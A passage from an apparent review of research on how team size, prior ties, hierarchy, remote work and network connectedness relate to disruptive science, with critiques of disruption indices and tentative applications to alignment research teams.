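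This is the most careful test of the original index, but its sample is narrow. It used only papers whose references were all in the database, which left about 2% of the papers from 2000 to 2005. Four-fifths of the final sample came from biology and medicine, and 1% from engineering.

### Scoring one reference at a time

Using data on about 47 million papers, Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the small-team advantage exists only because larger teams cite more references. This is a stronger claim than Petersen and colleagues make. Among papers from the same decade, each additional author is associated with roughly half a reference more.

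A longer reference list affects the score in two ways. Suppose the alignment paper in the example also cited a textbook that 1,000 other papers cite, and that five of the ten papers that had cited the alignment paper alone also cite the textbook. Those five move from N_F to N_B, which changes the numerator from −20 to −30. But N_R rises from 103 to 1,103, so the score is −30/1,143, or about −0.03. A highly developmental paper and a highly disruptive one would both score near zero if they cited enough popular sources. Huang and Xie found that, on average, scores fall steeply until a paper has about 30 references and then level off.

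To check that this pattern doesn't depend on the papers' content, they shuffled the citations between papers while keeping the number of citations almost unchanged. About 85% of the fall in scores remained, even though the shuffled network contained no information about which papers had displaced which.

Next they deleted references at random from papers by larger teams until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, then recalculated the disruption index. Disruption had previously fallen with team size, but now it rose, whether they counted citations for two years or for thirty.

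Huang and Xie's main balancing test relies on the premise that larger teams cite more references, but it uses papers from before 1990, for which the premise is shakier than they suggest. In their table, 1980s papers with ten or more authors averaged 22.3 references, while solo papers averaged 24.7. Larger teams clearly cited more in the 2010s, when the averages were 43.1 and 35.8. A few very long bibliographies can raise an average, so most solo papers from the 1980s may still have had shorter lists, and tests that included later papers gave similar results.

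The other weakness is that a list shortened by random deletion differs from a list that was short to begin with. An author who cites only ten works will probably choose the ten most important, while ten works picked at random from a list of forty will mostly be minor ones. In the worked example, deleting one of the two references leaves either the popular one, for a score of −0.14, or the obscure one, for a score of +0.84. The average is +0.35, so the paper now looks disruptive although nobody's use of it has changed. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain as well as how many, and they present the test as a diagnostic, not as proof of cause.

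That average of +0.35 is also the paper's score on the new measure they propose. The one-reference disruption index scores a paper against each of its references separately and then takes the average:

| Reference | Cite the paper only | Cite both | Cite the reference only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known paper | 10 | 30 | 100 | −20/140 = −0.14 |
| Obscure paper | 38 | 2 | 3 | 36/43 = +0.84 |
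| Average | | | | +0.35 |

The standard index is higher when people cite a paper without citing any of its sources, so one popular source can determine the result. The one-reference score is higher when a paper surpasses most of its sources, including those few people had read.

Larger teams score higher on the new measure. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors, and the pattern holds in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Scores for individual papers have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, far more than the effects Leibel and Bornmann found. However, a caption in Huang and Xie's supplementary material gives the rise as only 0.019, which would be about an eighth of a standard deviation.

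#### Testing the scores on famous papers

Huang and Xie tested whether each measure could distinguish papers that experts consider breakthroughs from ordinary papers. The figures below give the probability that a random paper from the first group scores higher than a random paper from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Recognised papers | Field | Papers tested | Disruption index | One-reference score |
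|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | Physics, chemistry, medicine | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards | Biomedicine | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| *Physical Review* Milestones | Physics | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | Several | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Turing Award | Computer science | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Test of Time awards | Computer science | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

The one-reference score does well on every list, while the standard index does worse than chance on two, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses the standard index to find important work. But experts may call a paper a breakthrough because it completed an existing line of research, and such a paper *should* have a low disruption score. The test therefore shows that the one-reference score can be used to identify important papers, but not that it can be used to distinguish disruptive papers from developmental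 ones.

### The reply from the small-team side

*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) is a reply based on this distinction. Lingfei Wu was also the first author of the 2019 study, and the reply returns to that study's example of a developmental paper, the 1995 report of a Bose–Einstein condensate made from sodium atoms. Another team had made the first condensate from rubidium shortly before, and the sodium team extended that work by producing one more than a hundred times larger.

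The sodium paper's standard index is −0.55, but its one-reference score is +0.61. Against the rubidium paper, its most-cited reference, it scores −0.59. Against less famous papers about methods of trapping atoms, it scores as high as +0.96. The one-reference score counts each comparison equally, so the minor ones outweigh the comparison with the rubidium paper, which is the one historians of physics would probably care about.

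Lin and colleagues show why this is likely to happen often. A comparison can be negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the focal paper also cite the reference, which is impossible when the reference has fewer than half as many citations as the focal paper. In the worked example, the alignment paper has 40 citations and the obscure reference has only five from other papers. Even if all five of those papers had also cited the alignment paper, the score would have been +0.75. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, so a well-cited paper collects many scores close to +1 regardless of how it relates to its main source.

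Lin and colleagues also looked at 511 Nobel-winning papers. The standard index gives 107 of them negative scores, which label them as developmental. The one-reference score makes 106 of those positive, so it leaves almost no developmental Nobel papers. But this comparison is partly circular, because the label comes from the standard index itself. History gives a separate reason to call the sodium paper developmental, but for the others Lin and colleagues offer only the disputed score.

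In the test on famous papers, ignoring a standard score's sign and using only its distance from zero raises its ability to identify Nobel papers from 0.78 to 0.89. The one-reference score reached 0.97. So about half of the one-reference score's advantage can be gained by ignoring the distinction between disruption and development.

There is some independent evidence that the sign is meaningful. For the 2019 study, 20 scientists nominated 190 papers as disruptive or developmental, and the standard index ranked a disruptive nominee above a developmental one 83% of the time. Seeing two example papers beforehand, including the sodium paper, may have influenced the scientists' choices. Neither side reports how well the one-reference score matches these nominations. That comparison would be a better test than prizes, though a small one.

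#### Comparing papers with equally long lists

Lin and colleagues also answer the original complaint about reference lists. Among papers with exactly 20 references, teams were more likely than solo authors to score in the bottom 5%, and the gap was especially large for teams of ten or more. The same was true at 30 and 40 references, so differences in the length of reference lists can't be the whole explanation.

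This supports the claim that large teams write more strongly developmental papers. It does not show that they write fewer disruptive ones, because a group can be over-represented at both extremes, as Nobel-winning papers are according to the same reply. Large teams' papers may be too, since they tend to get more citations, which makes N_R less dominant and moves scores away from zero in both directions. Repeating the comparison for the top 5% would settle this, but the reply reports only the bottom 5%.

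Huang and Xie also define a compromise between the two measures, a second version of their score that weights each reference by its number of citations, but they report results only for the unweighted version. In the worked example, the weighted score is −0.10, close to the standard index. If larger teams still scored higher with weighting, the objection about obscure references would be much weaker.

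#### A third group tests both measures

In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (November 2026), Zhou, Zhang and Bi tested eight indices, including both rivals, on 10.7 million papers. Their two main requirements were that an index should identify recognised papers better than chance and provide information that citation counts don't.

No index met both requirements. The standard index failed the first, while the one-reference score passed it but failed the second. Plain citation counts identified recognised papers better than any disruption index on all five lists, averaging 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the one-reference score and 0.47 for the standard index.

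The second requirement, that an index improve accuracy by at least 1%, is a little unfair. Citation counts already identified Nobel papers with an accuracy of 0.9986, so no index could have met Zhou and colleagues' requirement on that list. The other lists left room for improvement, but the one-reference score added at most half a percentage point.

The evidence also counts against each side on a point it had raised against the other. Lin and colleagues wrote that the standard index shows no consistent trend with the length of the reference list, but Zhou and colleagues found that scores fall as lists grow. The one-reference score rises with length, and that relationship is even stronger. It also rates review articles as more disruptive than original research on average, which is hard to defend because reviews mostly summarise what others have found.

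These results leave it uncertain whether large teams are more disruptive. Lin and colleagues' arithmetic implies that a paper's one-reference score tends to rise with its citations, and larger teams are known to get more citations. This may explain some of the increase from 0.19 to 0.25, but Huang and Xie report no comparison between teams whose papers have equal numbers of citations, so we can't tell how much.

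### Counting new concepts instead

Another way to measure novelty is to look for new ideas in the text of papers rather than in their citations. *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology* (Lin and Wu, 2023) analyzes 88 million papers published since 1800. It counts a paper as introducing a concept if the paper's title was the first to contain a label from a large catalogue of scientific topics. Only 0.47% of papers did so.

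Papers by two authors were the most likely to introduce a concept, ahead of solo papers, and the rate fell steadily as teams grew beyond two. Lin and Wu think this confirms the 2019 result, but the correlation between team size and introducing a concept was only −0.002. If small and large teams each wrote half of all papers, that would mean about 0.48% of small-team papers and 0.46% of large-team papers introduced a concept. The correlation was stronger but still weak for 6.6 million US patents, at −0.03.

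Publication date may explain part of even this small difference. A label can be new only once, so earlier papers may have had more new labels left to introduce. Because teams were much smaller in the nineteenth century than they are today, this would make small teams appear more inventive. Lin and Wu report no adjustment for year of publication.

Results are also mixed under other measures of novelty. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) describes earlier research on team size as inconsistent. One study it reviews found that novelty rises with team size and then falls, while another found that collaboration reduces novelty because joint projects tend to stay within established fields.

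### Average novelty and rare breakthroughs

Most of these results are about averages, which may be the wrong measure if a field depends on a few major discoveries. Suppose 95 of 100 solo papers score 0 for novelty and five score 1, while 100 large-team papers all score 0.06. The large teams have the higher average (0.06 against 0.05), but every breakthrough came from a solo author.

The share of papers among the most disruptive 5% is therefore more relevant than a difference in averages. It was 8.6% for solo papers and 1.4% for ten-author papers, but this ratio of six to one is probably too large. Leibel and Bornmann point out that papers with very few references get inflated scores, and many solo papers have short reference lists. The figures also exclude uncited papers, which make up 39.0% of solo papers and 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors in Huang and Xie's database. If uncited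 papers count as failures and the same shares apply to the 2019 data, the ratio falls to a little over four to one.

Evidence from Nobel Prizes is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that disruptive papers by small teams were nearly three times as common among prize-winning papers as among comparable ones. Huang and Xie found that prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same field and decade. Both findings can be true because a few very large collaborations can greatly raise an average.

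These figures all give the chance that a *paper* is a breakthrough, but someone deciding how to organise a group of researchers needs the chance per researcher or per year of work. Suppose ten people can either write one paper together, with a 4% chance of a breakthrough, or split into five pairs that each write a paper with a 1% chance. If the pairs' projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one pair makes a breakthrough is 4.9%, so splitting up is better. But if pairs take twice as long as the large team to finish a paper, their chance over the same period drops to about 2.5%, and working as one team is better.

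Evans makes a similar argument in the University of Chicago article. He recommends that funders act "like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and support many small, mostly unconnected projects, accepting that most will fail. This could be good advice even if large teams' papers are more novel on average. It depends on how quickly small teams work, how independent their projects are and whether the problem can be divided at all. Separate small teams could not have built the Large Hadron Collider, for example, as the article more or less concedes. None of the studies of disruption measures these factors.

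### What can be said about alignment

None of these studies scored alignment papers separately, and doing so would be difficult for now. Huang and Xie leave out everything published since 2020, because newer papers haven't had time to collect citations. That rule would exclude all 6,442 safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's conference data. Lin, Li and Wu consider ten years the minimum for a stable score, which in late 2026 means papers from 2016 or earlier, before much serious alignment research had been published.

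The standard index would also have trouble with the papers that are old enough, because many of them cite famous machine-learning papers. If an alignment paper with 400 citations cites a paper with 100,000, its score must fall between about -0.004 and 0.004, however original it is. The one-reference score avoids this by treating the famous paper as just one item in the reference list, but then the obscure items push the score upwards. Because the number of safety papers has grown so fast, comparing papers from different years would be even riskier than in science as a whole.

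A study based on ordinary citation databases would miss much of the field's work, including that of many of the smallest teams and some of the largest. Databases of journals and conferences generally don't index Alignment Forum posts, most of which have a single author or a small team. They also cover company reports patchily, and some of those have dozens of authors. If a new idea first appeared in a forum post and later in a conference paper, researchers using these databases might credit the paper with introducing it.

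Computer science provides the closest substitute for evidence on alignment research, but that evidence is thin. Computer science was an exception to the small-team pattern in 2019, possibly because the data lacked conference papers. Huang and Xie's database is broader, and their measure identified award-winning computer science papers well. But they had only 38 Turing Award papers, and their Test of Time list comes from twelve conference series on subjects such as databases, computer vision and software engineering. The list doesn't include NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main general conferences on machine learning.

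The most reasonable guess is that team size makes little difference to average novelty in alignment, since the effect in other fields is tiny on the original index and changes sign with the measure. Who is on the team and whether they have worked together before may matter more. The evidence leans towards small teams for rare breakthroughs, but it comes from an index with known faults and mostly from fields that need much less computing power than training a large language model. The 2019 pattern may therefore fit a theorist better than a team running experiments on a frontier model.

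Counting new concepts would be a more practical way to study the question in alignment than either disruption score, because it doesn't require a ten-year wait and can include forum posts. Researchers could list the concepts that the field now uses, find the post, preprint or company report that introduced each one, and record how many people wrote it. They would then need to compare those documents with others of the same kind from the same year, and estimate how much working time went into each document. The list would depend on how the researchers defined alignment.

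## Prior ties, hierarchy and distance within a team

Teams of the same size can differ in how many papers their members have written together, whether one person makes all the decisions, and whether they share an office or live in different cities. This section uses two invented alignment teams of five as examples. The lab team works at one company, and all five members have published with one another. The fellowship team has a mentor, two of the mentor's regular co-authors, and two trainees who have never published with each other or with anyone else on the team. No one has measured how these differences affect alignment research, so everything below about the two teams is inferred from other fields.

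### How people choose their teammates

*Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues, 2005) models how a field's network grows one team at a time. Besides team size, the model has two parameters. The first, p, is the probability that a place on a team goes to an incumbent (someone already in the network) instead of a newcomer. The second, q, applies when an incumbent joins a team that already includes another incumbent. With probability q, the new member is drawn from the past collaborators of people on the team, and otherwise at random from all incumbents.

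In social psychology, for example, p is 0.56 and q is 0.78. A two-person team therefore has two incumbents about 31% of the time (0.56 × 0.56), and two people who chose to work together again about 24% of the time.

Guimerà and colleagues estimated the parameters for four sciences, using 32 journals, and for 2,258 Broadway musicals.

| Field | Places filled by incumbents (p) | Tendency to repeat (q) | Ties that repeat an earlier one |
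|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals | 0.52 | 0.77 | 16% |
| Social psychology | 0.56 | 0.78 | 22% |
| Economics | 0.57 | 0.73 | 22% |
| Ecology | 0.59 | 0.76 | 23% |
| Astronomy | 0.76 | 0.82 | 39% |

The parameters also affect whether a field forms one large component. More incumbents make this more likely, while a stronger tendency to repeat past collaborations makes it less likely, because people work with those they already know instead of forming new ties. The model's predictions were fairly close. For economics, it predicted that 50% of people would be in the largest component, and the actual figure was 54%.

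To see whether team assembly affects quality, Guimerà and colleagues compared journals by impact factor, a measure of how often people cite a journal's recent papers. In social psychology, economics and ecology, teams publishing in journals with higher impact factors had more incumbents and fewer repeat collaborations. In astronomy, neither made a significant difference. The best team would then be made up of experienced people who have not worked together before.

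But this comparison covers six to ten journals per field, so it provides little evidence about individual teams. Guimerà and colleagues also built a separate network for each journal, so a veteran publishing in a journal for the first time counts as a newcomer. A journal that tends to accept authors it has published before would have a high p, whether or not experience improves the work.

The model's assumption that a team fills each place independently also fails in some journals. In the *Journal of Social Psychology*, incumbents filled 32% of places. If each place were independent, about 10% of ties would join two incumbents, yet 12% of all ties joined incumbents who had already worked together. Whole groups must have returned together. *Academic team formation as evolving hypergraphs* (2010) reports the same tendency for groups of three or more, and *REM beyond dyads* (2019) found that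 researchers mostly pick familiar co-authors.

Alignment probably has a much lower share of incumbents than any of these fields. Roytburg and Miller's conference data on safety and ethics contain 3.2 distinct authors per paper, and each author counts as a newcomer on their first paper. If the papers averaged four or five authors, incumbents filled between 20% and 36% of author places. The true share is higher, because the data start in 2020 and people who had published earlier count as new. Both invented teams have experienced members, but all ten pairs in the lab team have worked together before, compared with three of the ten in the fellowship team.

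### Working with strangers

Repeat collaboration may help a team because people who know each other spend less time on misunderstandings, but it may hurt if they stop disagreeing and stop looking for ideas elsewhere. *Team formation and team performance* (2022) describes the earlier evidence as contradictory. It suggests that a moderate amount of repetition should work best, but notes that no one had rigorously established how much that is.

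*The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) measured a team's freshness as the share of members who have never published with anyone else on the team. The lab team scores 0, and the fellowship team scores 0.4 because of its two trainees. In 482,566 papers from the American Physical Society's journals, fresher teams had higher disruption scores. This held in every period and among teams whose members had written similar numbers of papers. Data from computer science and chemistry gave consistent results.

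Freshness also changed the effect of team size. Disruption fell as teams grew among teams with no strangers, as in the 2019 study by Wu and colleagues, but rose among teams made up entirely of strangers. Zeng and colleagues suggest that large teams look less original because so few of them are fresh. In their data, 54% of two-author teams were entirely fresh, compared with 4.6% of eight-author teams. But the rising trend depends on few papers at the upper end, since only about 320 of the 6,965 eight-author papers came from entirely fresh teams.

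Fresh teams had fewer citations after ten years, but the difference disappeared when Zeng and colleagues compared teams with similar past output. They also found that counting the new pairs on a team added almost nothing to counting the new people, meaning those who had never worked with anyone else on the team. Combining two long-standing groups creates many new pairs but no new people in this sense, so this result suggests it would do less for originality than adding someone from outside.

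The disruption index may itself favour fresh teams. A team with a shared history usually has joint papers to cite, and people who build on its new paper are likely to cite some of those earlier papers too, which lowers the new paper's score. Zeng and colleagues report no check that adjusts for self-citation or for reference list length, which Huang and Xie consider the main source of false differences between groups. Zeng and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the fresh team or the original idea comes first, since someone with an original idea may look for new people to work on it.

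Patents offer some evidence that doesn't depend on disruption scores. *Revealing the Intricate Effect of Collaboration on Innovation* found that inventor teams' most successful patents were usually among their first ten. But this would happen even if teams never got stale, as long as few of them filed many more than ten, because a team that has filed only six patents together must have its best one among its first ten.

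The physics result would favour the fellowship team over the lab team in alignment research. It gives no reason to expect this advantage to last, because the fellowship team's freshness is zero after one paper together.

### Joining separate groups

*Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) links team members who published together in the previous five years. It defines a team's structural diversity as the number of separate components in this network divided by the number of members. In the fellowship team, the mentor and two co-authors form one component and each of the two trainees forms another, so structural diversity is 3/5, or 0.6. This measure is related to freshness but not identical to it.

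| Prior ties in a team of five | Separate groups | Structural diversity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have published together | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two pairs and one stranger | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Three together and two strangers | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Five strangers | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Peng and colleagues analyzed 260.4 million papers from 1900 to 2025. They found that disruption rose by 0.025 standard deviations for each standard deviation of structural diversity, after adjusting for field, year, team size, freshness, the wording of the title and the last author's experience. This effect is tiny. If disruption scores followed a bell curve and two teams differed by one standard deviation in structural diversity, the more diverse team's paper would have the higher score 50.7% of the time.

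Together, the variables in the model explained 1.4% of the variation in disruption. Peng and colleagues also report that structural diversity alone explained 61.9%, but that figure comes from averages of large groups of papers, and averaging removes nearly all the differences between individual papers.

The association was stronger in larger teams. Larger teams generally had lower disruption scores, but by the model's coefficients this reverses only in teams with unusually high structural diversity, about 1.8 standard deviations or more above average.

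The largest effect Peng and colleagues report for any single field is 0.014, in medicine, yet their estimate for all fields together is 0.025. A combined estimate would normally fall between the lowest and highest field estimates. They do not explain the gap, and the true overall effect may be about half what they report.

The size of the sample is also a problem. Huang and Xie used the same database and had 47 million papers left after excluding recent papers, uncited papers and those with fewer than five references. Recent papers are unlikely to account for the whole difference, so a large part of Peng and colleagues' sample probably has few recorded references or no citations. An uncited paper scores zero on the disruption index, and a cited paper with no recorded references scores +1 whatever it contains. If the database lacks both the reference lists of old or obscure papers and their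 authors' earlier publications, those papers will look disruptive and their authors will look like strangers, which could create the association. Peng and colleagues required authors to have some traceable history, and they report similar results after improving the identification of authors, but they list no adjustment for the number of references.

#### Does structural diversity cause disruption?

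Peng and colleagues offer two further analyses to support the claim in their title that structural diversity "drives" innovation. In one, they used 690,972 computer science papers and matched teams in the top quarter for structural diversity with similar teams in the bottom quarter. The diverse teams averaged 0.06 standard deviations above the mean for disruption, and the less diverse teams averaged 0.06 below.

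Matching accounts only for measured differences. The matched teams were similar in size, field experience and the other variables from the main model, but they might still have differed in the length of their reference lists or the originality of their initial ideas. The gap of 0.12 is also surprisingly large. The top and bottom quarters of a bell curve are about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, so the gap implies an effect of nearly 0.05 per standard deviation. That is about eight times the average of 0.006 for the applied sciences, including computer science, in the separate analysis by field. Better data on authors may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues don't discuss it.

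The other analysis uses a 2012 policy change at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that made more multi-institution projects eligible for funding. Peng and colleagues compared 18,267 NSF-funded computer science papers from 2010 and 2011 with 23,191 from 2012 and 2013. The average number of separate groups per team rose from 2.10 to 2.28, and structural diversity and disruption also rose.

This design has no comparison group of papers unaffected by the policy. Peng and colleagues partly make up for this by scoring each paper's disruption relative to other papers from the same field and year. A general change in how computer scientists cite would mostly cancel out, but a change in what the NSF funded or how much it gave would not. The timing is also doubtful, because research usually takes a year or more to get from a grant to a published paper, so many of the 2012 papers must have come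 from teams that formed under the old rules.

Peng and colleagues write that they do not regard their policy analysis as a definitive causal estimate. The same caution should apply to the whole paper, including its title. Showing that structural diversity *causes* more disruptive work requires a causal design and a sound measure of disruption, and the study has neither. It does report that structural diversity is positively associated with a separate novelty index, which makes it less likely that the finding is only an artifact of the disruption index.

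The prediction for alignment is therefore weak. Even if the gap between the lab team's 0.2 and the fellowship team's 0.6 amounts to two standard deviations, the expected difference in disruption is only 0.05 standard deviations. The measure may also exaggerate how differently the trainees think. Peng and colleagues criticise freshness because strangers may come from the same intellectual lineage, but their own measure has the same weakness. Two trainees who learned alignment from the same course and forum count as two separate groups if they have never published together.

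### A synergy score calculated from team size

In *Synergy, not size*, Zheng and Hou (2025) analysed 14.3 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and concluded that "collaborative synergy" accounts for 75–85% of the relationship between team composition and disruption. However, their synergy score cannot distinguish between teams of the same size, so it cannot explain why those teams differ.

Zheng and Hou assume that scientists choose the team sizes that work best, so a common size must be a productive one. For each field, they calculate the share of all author places that belongs to teams of each size, then multiply it by the team size and a constant for the field to get a synergy score. Suppose a field has 50 solo papers, 30 papers by two authors and 20 by three. That makes 170 author places, with 50 on solo papers, 60 on two-author papers and 60 on three-author papers. The synergy scores are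 about 0.9, 2.1 and 3.2. Teams of three score highest even though they wrote the fewest papers, and the calculation does not include any measure of the papers' quality.

Every three-person team in a field therefore gets the same score. When Zheng and Hou test whether synergy explains the effect of team size, they use one function of team size to explain another. The test can show only that the relationship between size and disruption is not a straight line.

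Zheng and Hou's results on "key authors" concern differences between teams of equal size. They call someone a key author if they rank in the top 10% of their field for past disruption, citations or number of papers. Papers with a key author had disruption scores 561% higher than papers without one. The percentage is large because the average score is close to zero, and the matched difference was about 0.015 on a scale from −1 to +1. Having an author with a record of disruptive papers raised the score by 0.0152, while having a highly cited author lowered it by 0.0150.

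The effect of past disruption may partly reflect citation habits. In Zheng and Hou's version of the index, a later paper counts against the original only if it cites at least five of the original's references. A paper with four references can therefore never score below zero, and someone who usually cites few references will tend to have high scores on both past and present papers. An alignment lab shouldn't infer from this study that it needs a star, or that three is the right team size.

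### Who gets to lead

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, studied how many members of a team help direct its research. They collected 89,575 statements of which author did what, from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. Activities such as conceiving, designing, supervising and writing tended to go together, and Xu and colleagues call people who do them leaders. People who only collected data, ran analyses or commented count as support. The lead ratio is the share of authors who are leaders, so a five-person team has a ratio of 0.2 if one person directs everyone else and 1 if all five help direct the work. The average was about 0.4.

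Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict people's roles from details such as their position in the author list and their career age. They applied it to 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. Flatter teams, those with a higher lead ratio, were more likely to produce papers with unusual combinations of topics. Their papers were also less developmental, and had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, while supporting members published more in flat ones.

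These patterns also held when Xu and colleagues compared papers by the same person and adjusted for team size, funding and differences in career age, so flat teams probably don't do better only because they attract more original people. People may still take different projects to different kinds of team, and Xu and colleagues say the causality is unclear.

The estimated ratios are also imprecise. Their correlation with the ratios from the statements was 0.66, so they capture a little under half of the variation. The model estimates roles partly from how much a paper's references and topics overlap with each author's earlier work. Those references and topics also affect how novel or disruptive the paper looks, so some of the association may be an artifact of using the same inputs for both.

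Trends over time also differ between datasets. Xu and colleagues found that hierarchy had become more common: the share of teams with a lead ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. But *Not Just Large* (2026), which draws on 150,817 papers with contribution statements, found that teams were getting flatter in every country it covered. It uses contributions that authors reported, whereas Xu and colleagues' figures for 1950 must come from the model's predictions.

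Hierarchy may suit some kinds of work better than others. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) measured power by career age and found that flat teams had more impact. It also cites earlier research in which flat structures helped with ambiguous, creative tasks and hierarchies helped with stable, predictable ones. Alignment research includes both. Working out what it would mean for a model to be honest is ambiguous and creative, while running an established evaluation on twenty new models is closer to stable, predictable work.

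How flat each invented team is depends on who designs the project, not on whether the team is a fellowship or a lab. A fellowship gives a trainee a chance to lead, but the lead ratio is 0.2 if the mentor hands over a finished plan. In a lab where all five researchers design the project together, the ratio is 1. If the findings of Xu and colleagues carry over, a programme might benefit from giving trainees a larger part in choosing and designing the project, without changing who is on the team.

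### Working at a distance

Many fellowship teams include a mentor from another institution, who may live in another city. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared on-site and remote teams using 20.1 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4.1 million patents from 1976 to 2020. It counted a team as on-site if all its members had addresses in the same city, so a team from two universities in Pittsburgh is on-site even if its members never meet.

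In the raw data, 28% of papers by on-site teams had a disruption score above zero, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart. For patents, the figures were 67% and 55%. Most of these differences disappeared when Lin and colleagues compared the same people's work and adjusted for field, period, team size, career age, mix of disciplines and strength of ties. The probability of a score above zero then fell with distance only from 20.4% to 19.5% for papers and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents.

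The disadvantage of being remote has shrunk for papers but grown for patents. In a model that separates the periods, being remote lowered the probability for papers by 1.3 percentage points before 2000 and by 0.8 points afterwards. For patents, the reduction grew from 0.6 points to 0.9, so better communication tools have not reduced the disadvantage everywhere.

Lin and colleagues also checked a measure that does not depend on citations: how often papers introduce a new scientific concept. On-site teams did so in 0.40% of their papers and remote teams in 0.32%, or a fifth less often. However, these figures do not include the adjustments that removed most of the gap in disruption.

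#### Who thinks of the idea

Using the same set of contribution statements as Xu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues compared the roles of 21,373 scientists who had worked on both on-site and remote teams. These scientists helped to conceive the research on 63% of their on-site papers but only 51% of their remote ones. Their share of the writing and analysis was also lower on remote teams, while their part in performing experiments was almost the same, at 42% and 43%. Adjusting for field, period and team size reduced the 12-point difference in conceiving research to about 5 points.

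Among 15,294 pairs who had worked together both on-site and remotely, the chance that both helped to conceive a paper was 33.5% when they were on-site and 28.3% when they were remote. With the same adjustments, the difference was 2 percentage points. These comparisons are probably the strongest evidence in the study, because they compare the same people and don't use the disruption index. But pairs often separate because one of them finishes a degree or changes jobs, and a former student may contribute less to an old supervisor's project because they now have projects of their own.

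Distance mattered most when one author was much better known than the other. In on-site teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, regardless of the gap in their citation counts. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for equally cited authors and 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. A remote fellowship with a famous mentor resembles the second case. If the pattern holds in alignment, the trainee is more likely to run the mentor's experiments than to help choose the question.

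Lin and colleagues' finding may not hold to the same extent in alignment research. They used only journal articles, and the contribution statements come from four journals that publish a lot of laboratory science. Alignment researchers mostly work on computers and can share code, results and half-formed ideas online from anywhere. The study also left out papers with any author who listed more than one affiliation, which removes many of the people who, according to the Columbia students, connect companies and universities in AI safety.

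Lin and colleagues' model also allows a rough comparison between the effects of new ties and distance. Teams in which at least two members had few collaborators in common were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have a disruption score above zero, while remote teams were 0.9 points less likely. By these estimates, a fellowship that connected strangers in different cities would lose slightly more from distance than it gained from new ties, while one that brought them to the same city would keep the gain. Both effects are small next to the average probability of about 20%, so neither is a strong reason to reject a well-suited mentor who lives far away.

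## How closely a research field should be connected

A team that recruits a stranger also connects two parts of its field. If many teams do this, each new result reaches more people sooner. But philosophers and economists have built models in which a well-connected field settles on the wrong answer more often than a loosely connected one. A link in these models means that one researcher sees another's results, whether or not they write a paper together.

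### How a field can abandon the better method

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher uses the new method if they think it is more likely than not to be better. They all then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the researchers they are linked to.

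Researchers learn only from work on the new method, because the old method's success rate is already known. If everyone mistakenly goes back to the old method, the field gets no more evidence and can never correct the mistake.

The revision follows Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A belief of 0.66 means odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. For each result that a researcher sees,

new odds = old odds × P(result if the new method is better) / P(result if it is worse)

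In Zollman's example, four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, initially believe that a new treatment is better with probabilities 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. C and D are above one half, so they try it. The treatment is in fact better, but each gets a slightly disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

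| Researcher | Starting belief | If everyone sees both results | If they stand in a line, C–A–B–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When everyone sees both results, even D's confidence in the better treatment falls below one half, and all four abandon that treatment for good. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

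The last column extends the example to a line in which people see only their own results and those of the people next to them. D never hears about C's bad result, so D carries on using the new treatment. If D's next two results are good, and each multiplies the odds by 1.5, B's belief rises to 0.59 and B starts using it too. B's results can then persuade A, and A's can persuade C. If D's next result is bad, everyone gives up, but the chance of those three bad results is only 6.4%. D could still have a run of bad luck later.

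Zollman then simulated larger groups with random starting beliefs, running each network 10,000 times. Groups found the better method more often in a cycle, where each researcher hears from two neighbours, than in a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six people and found that density predicted success better than any other common measure. In networks of six, the success rate was always between 80% and 90%. Four of the five most accurate had so few links that losing any one would have split the network in two, while the five fastest were complete or nearly so.

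A well-connected group is fragile because everyone sees unlucky results at once. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed methods in the complete network of six as in the most reliable one.

### When the effect disappears

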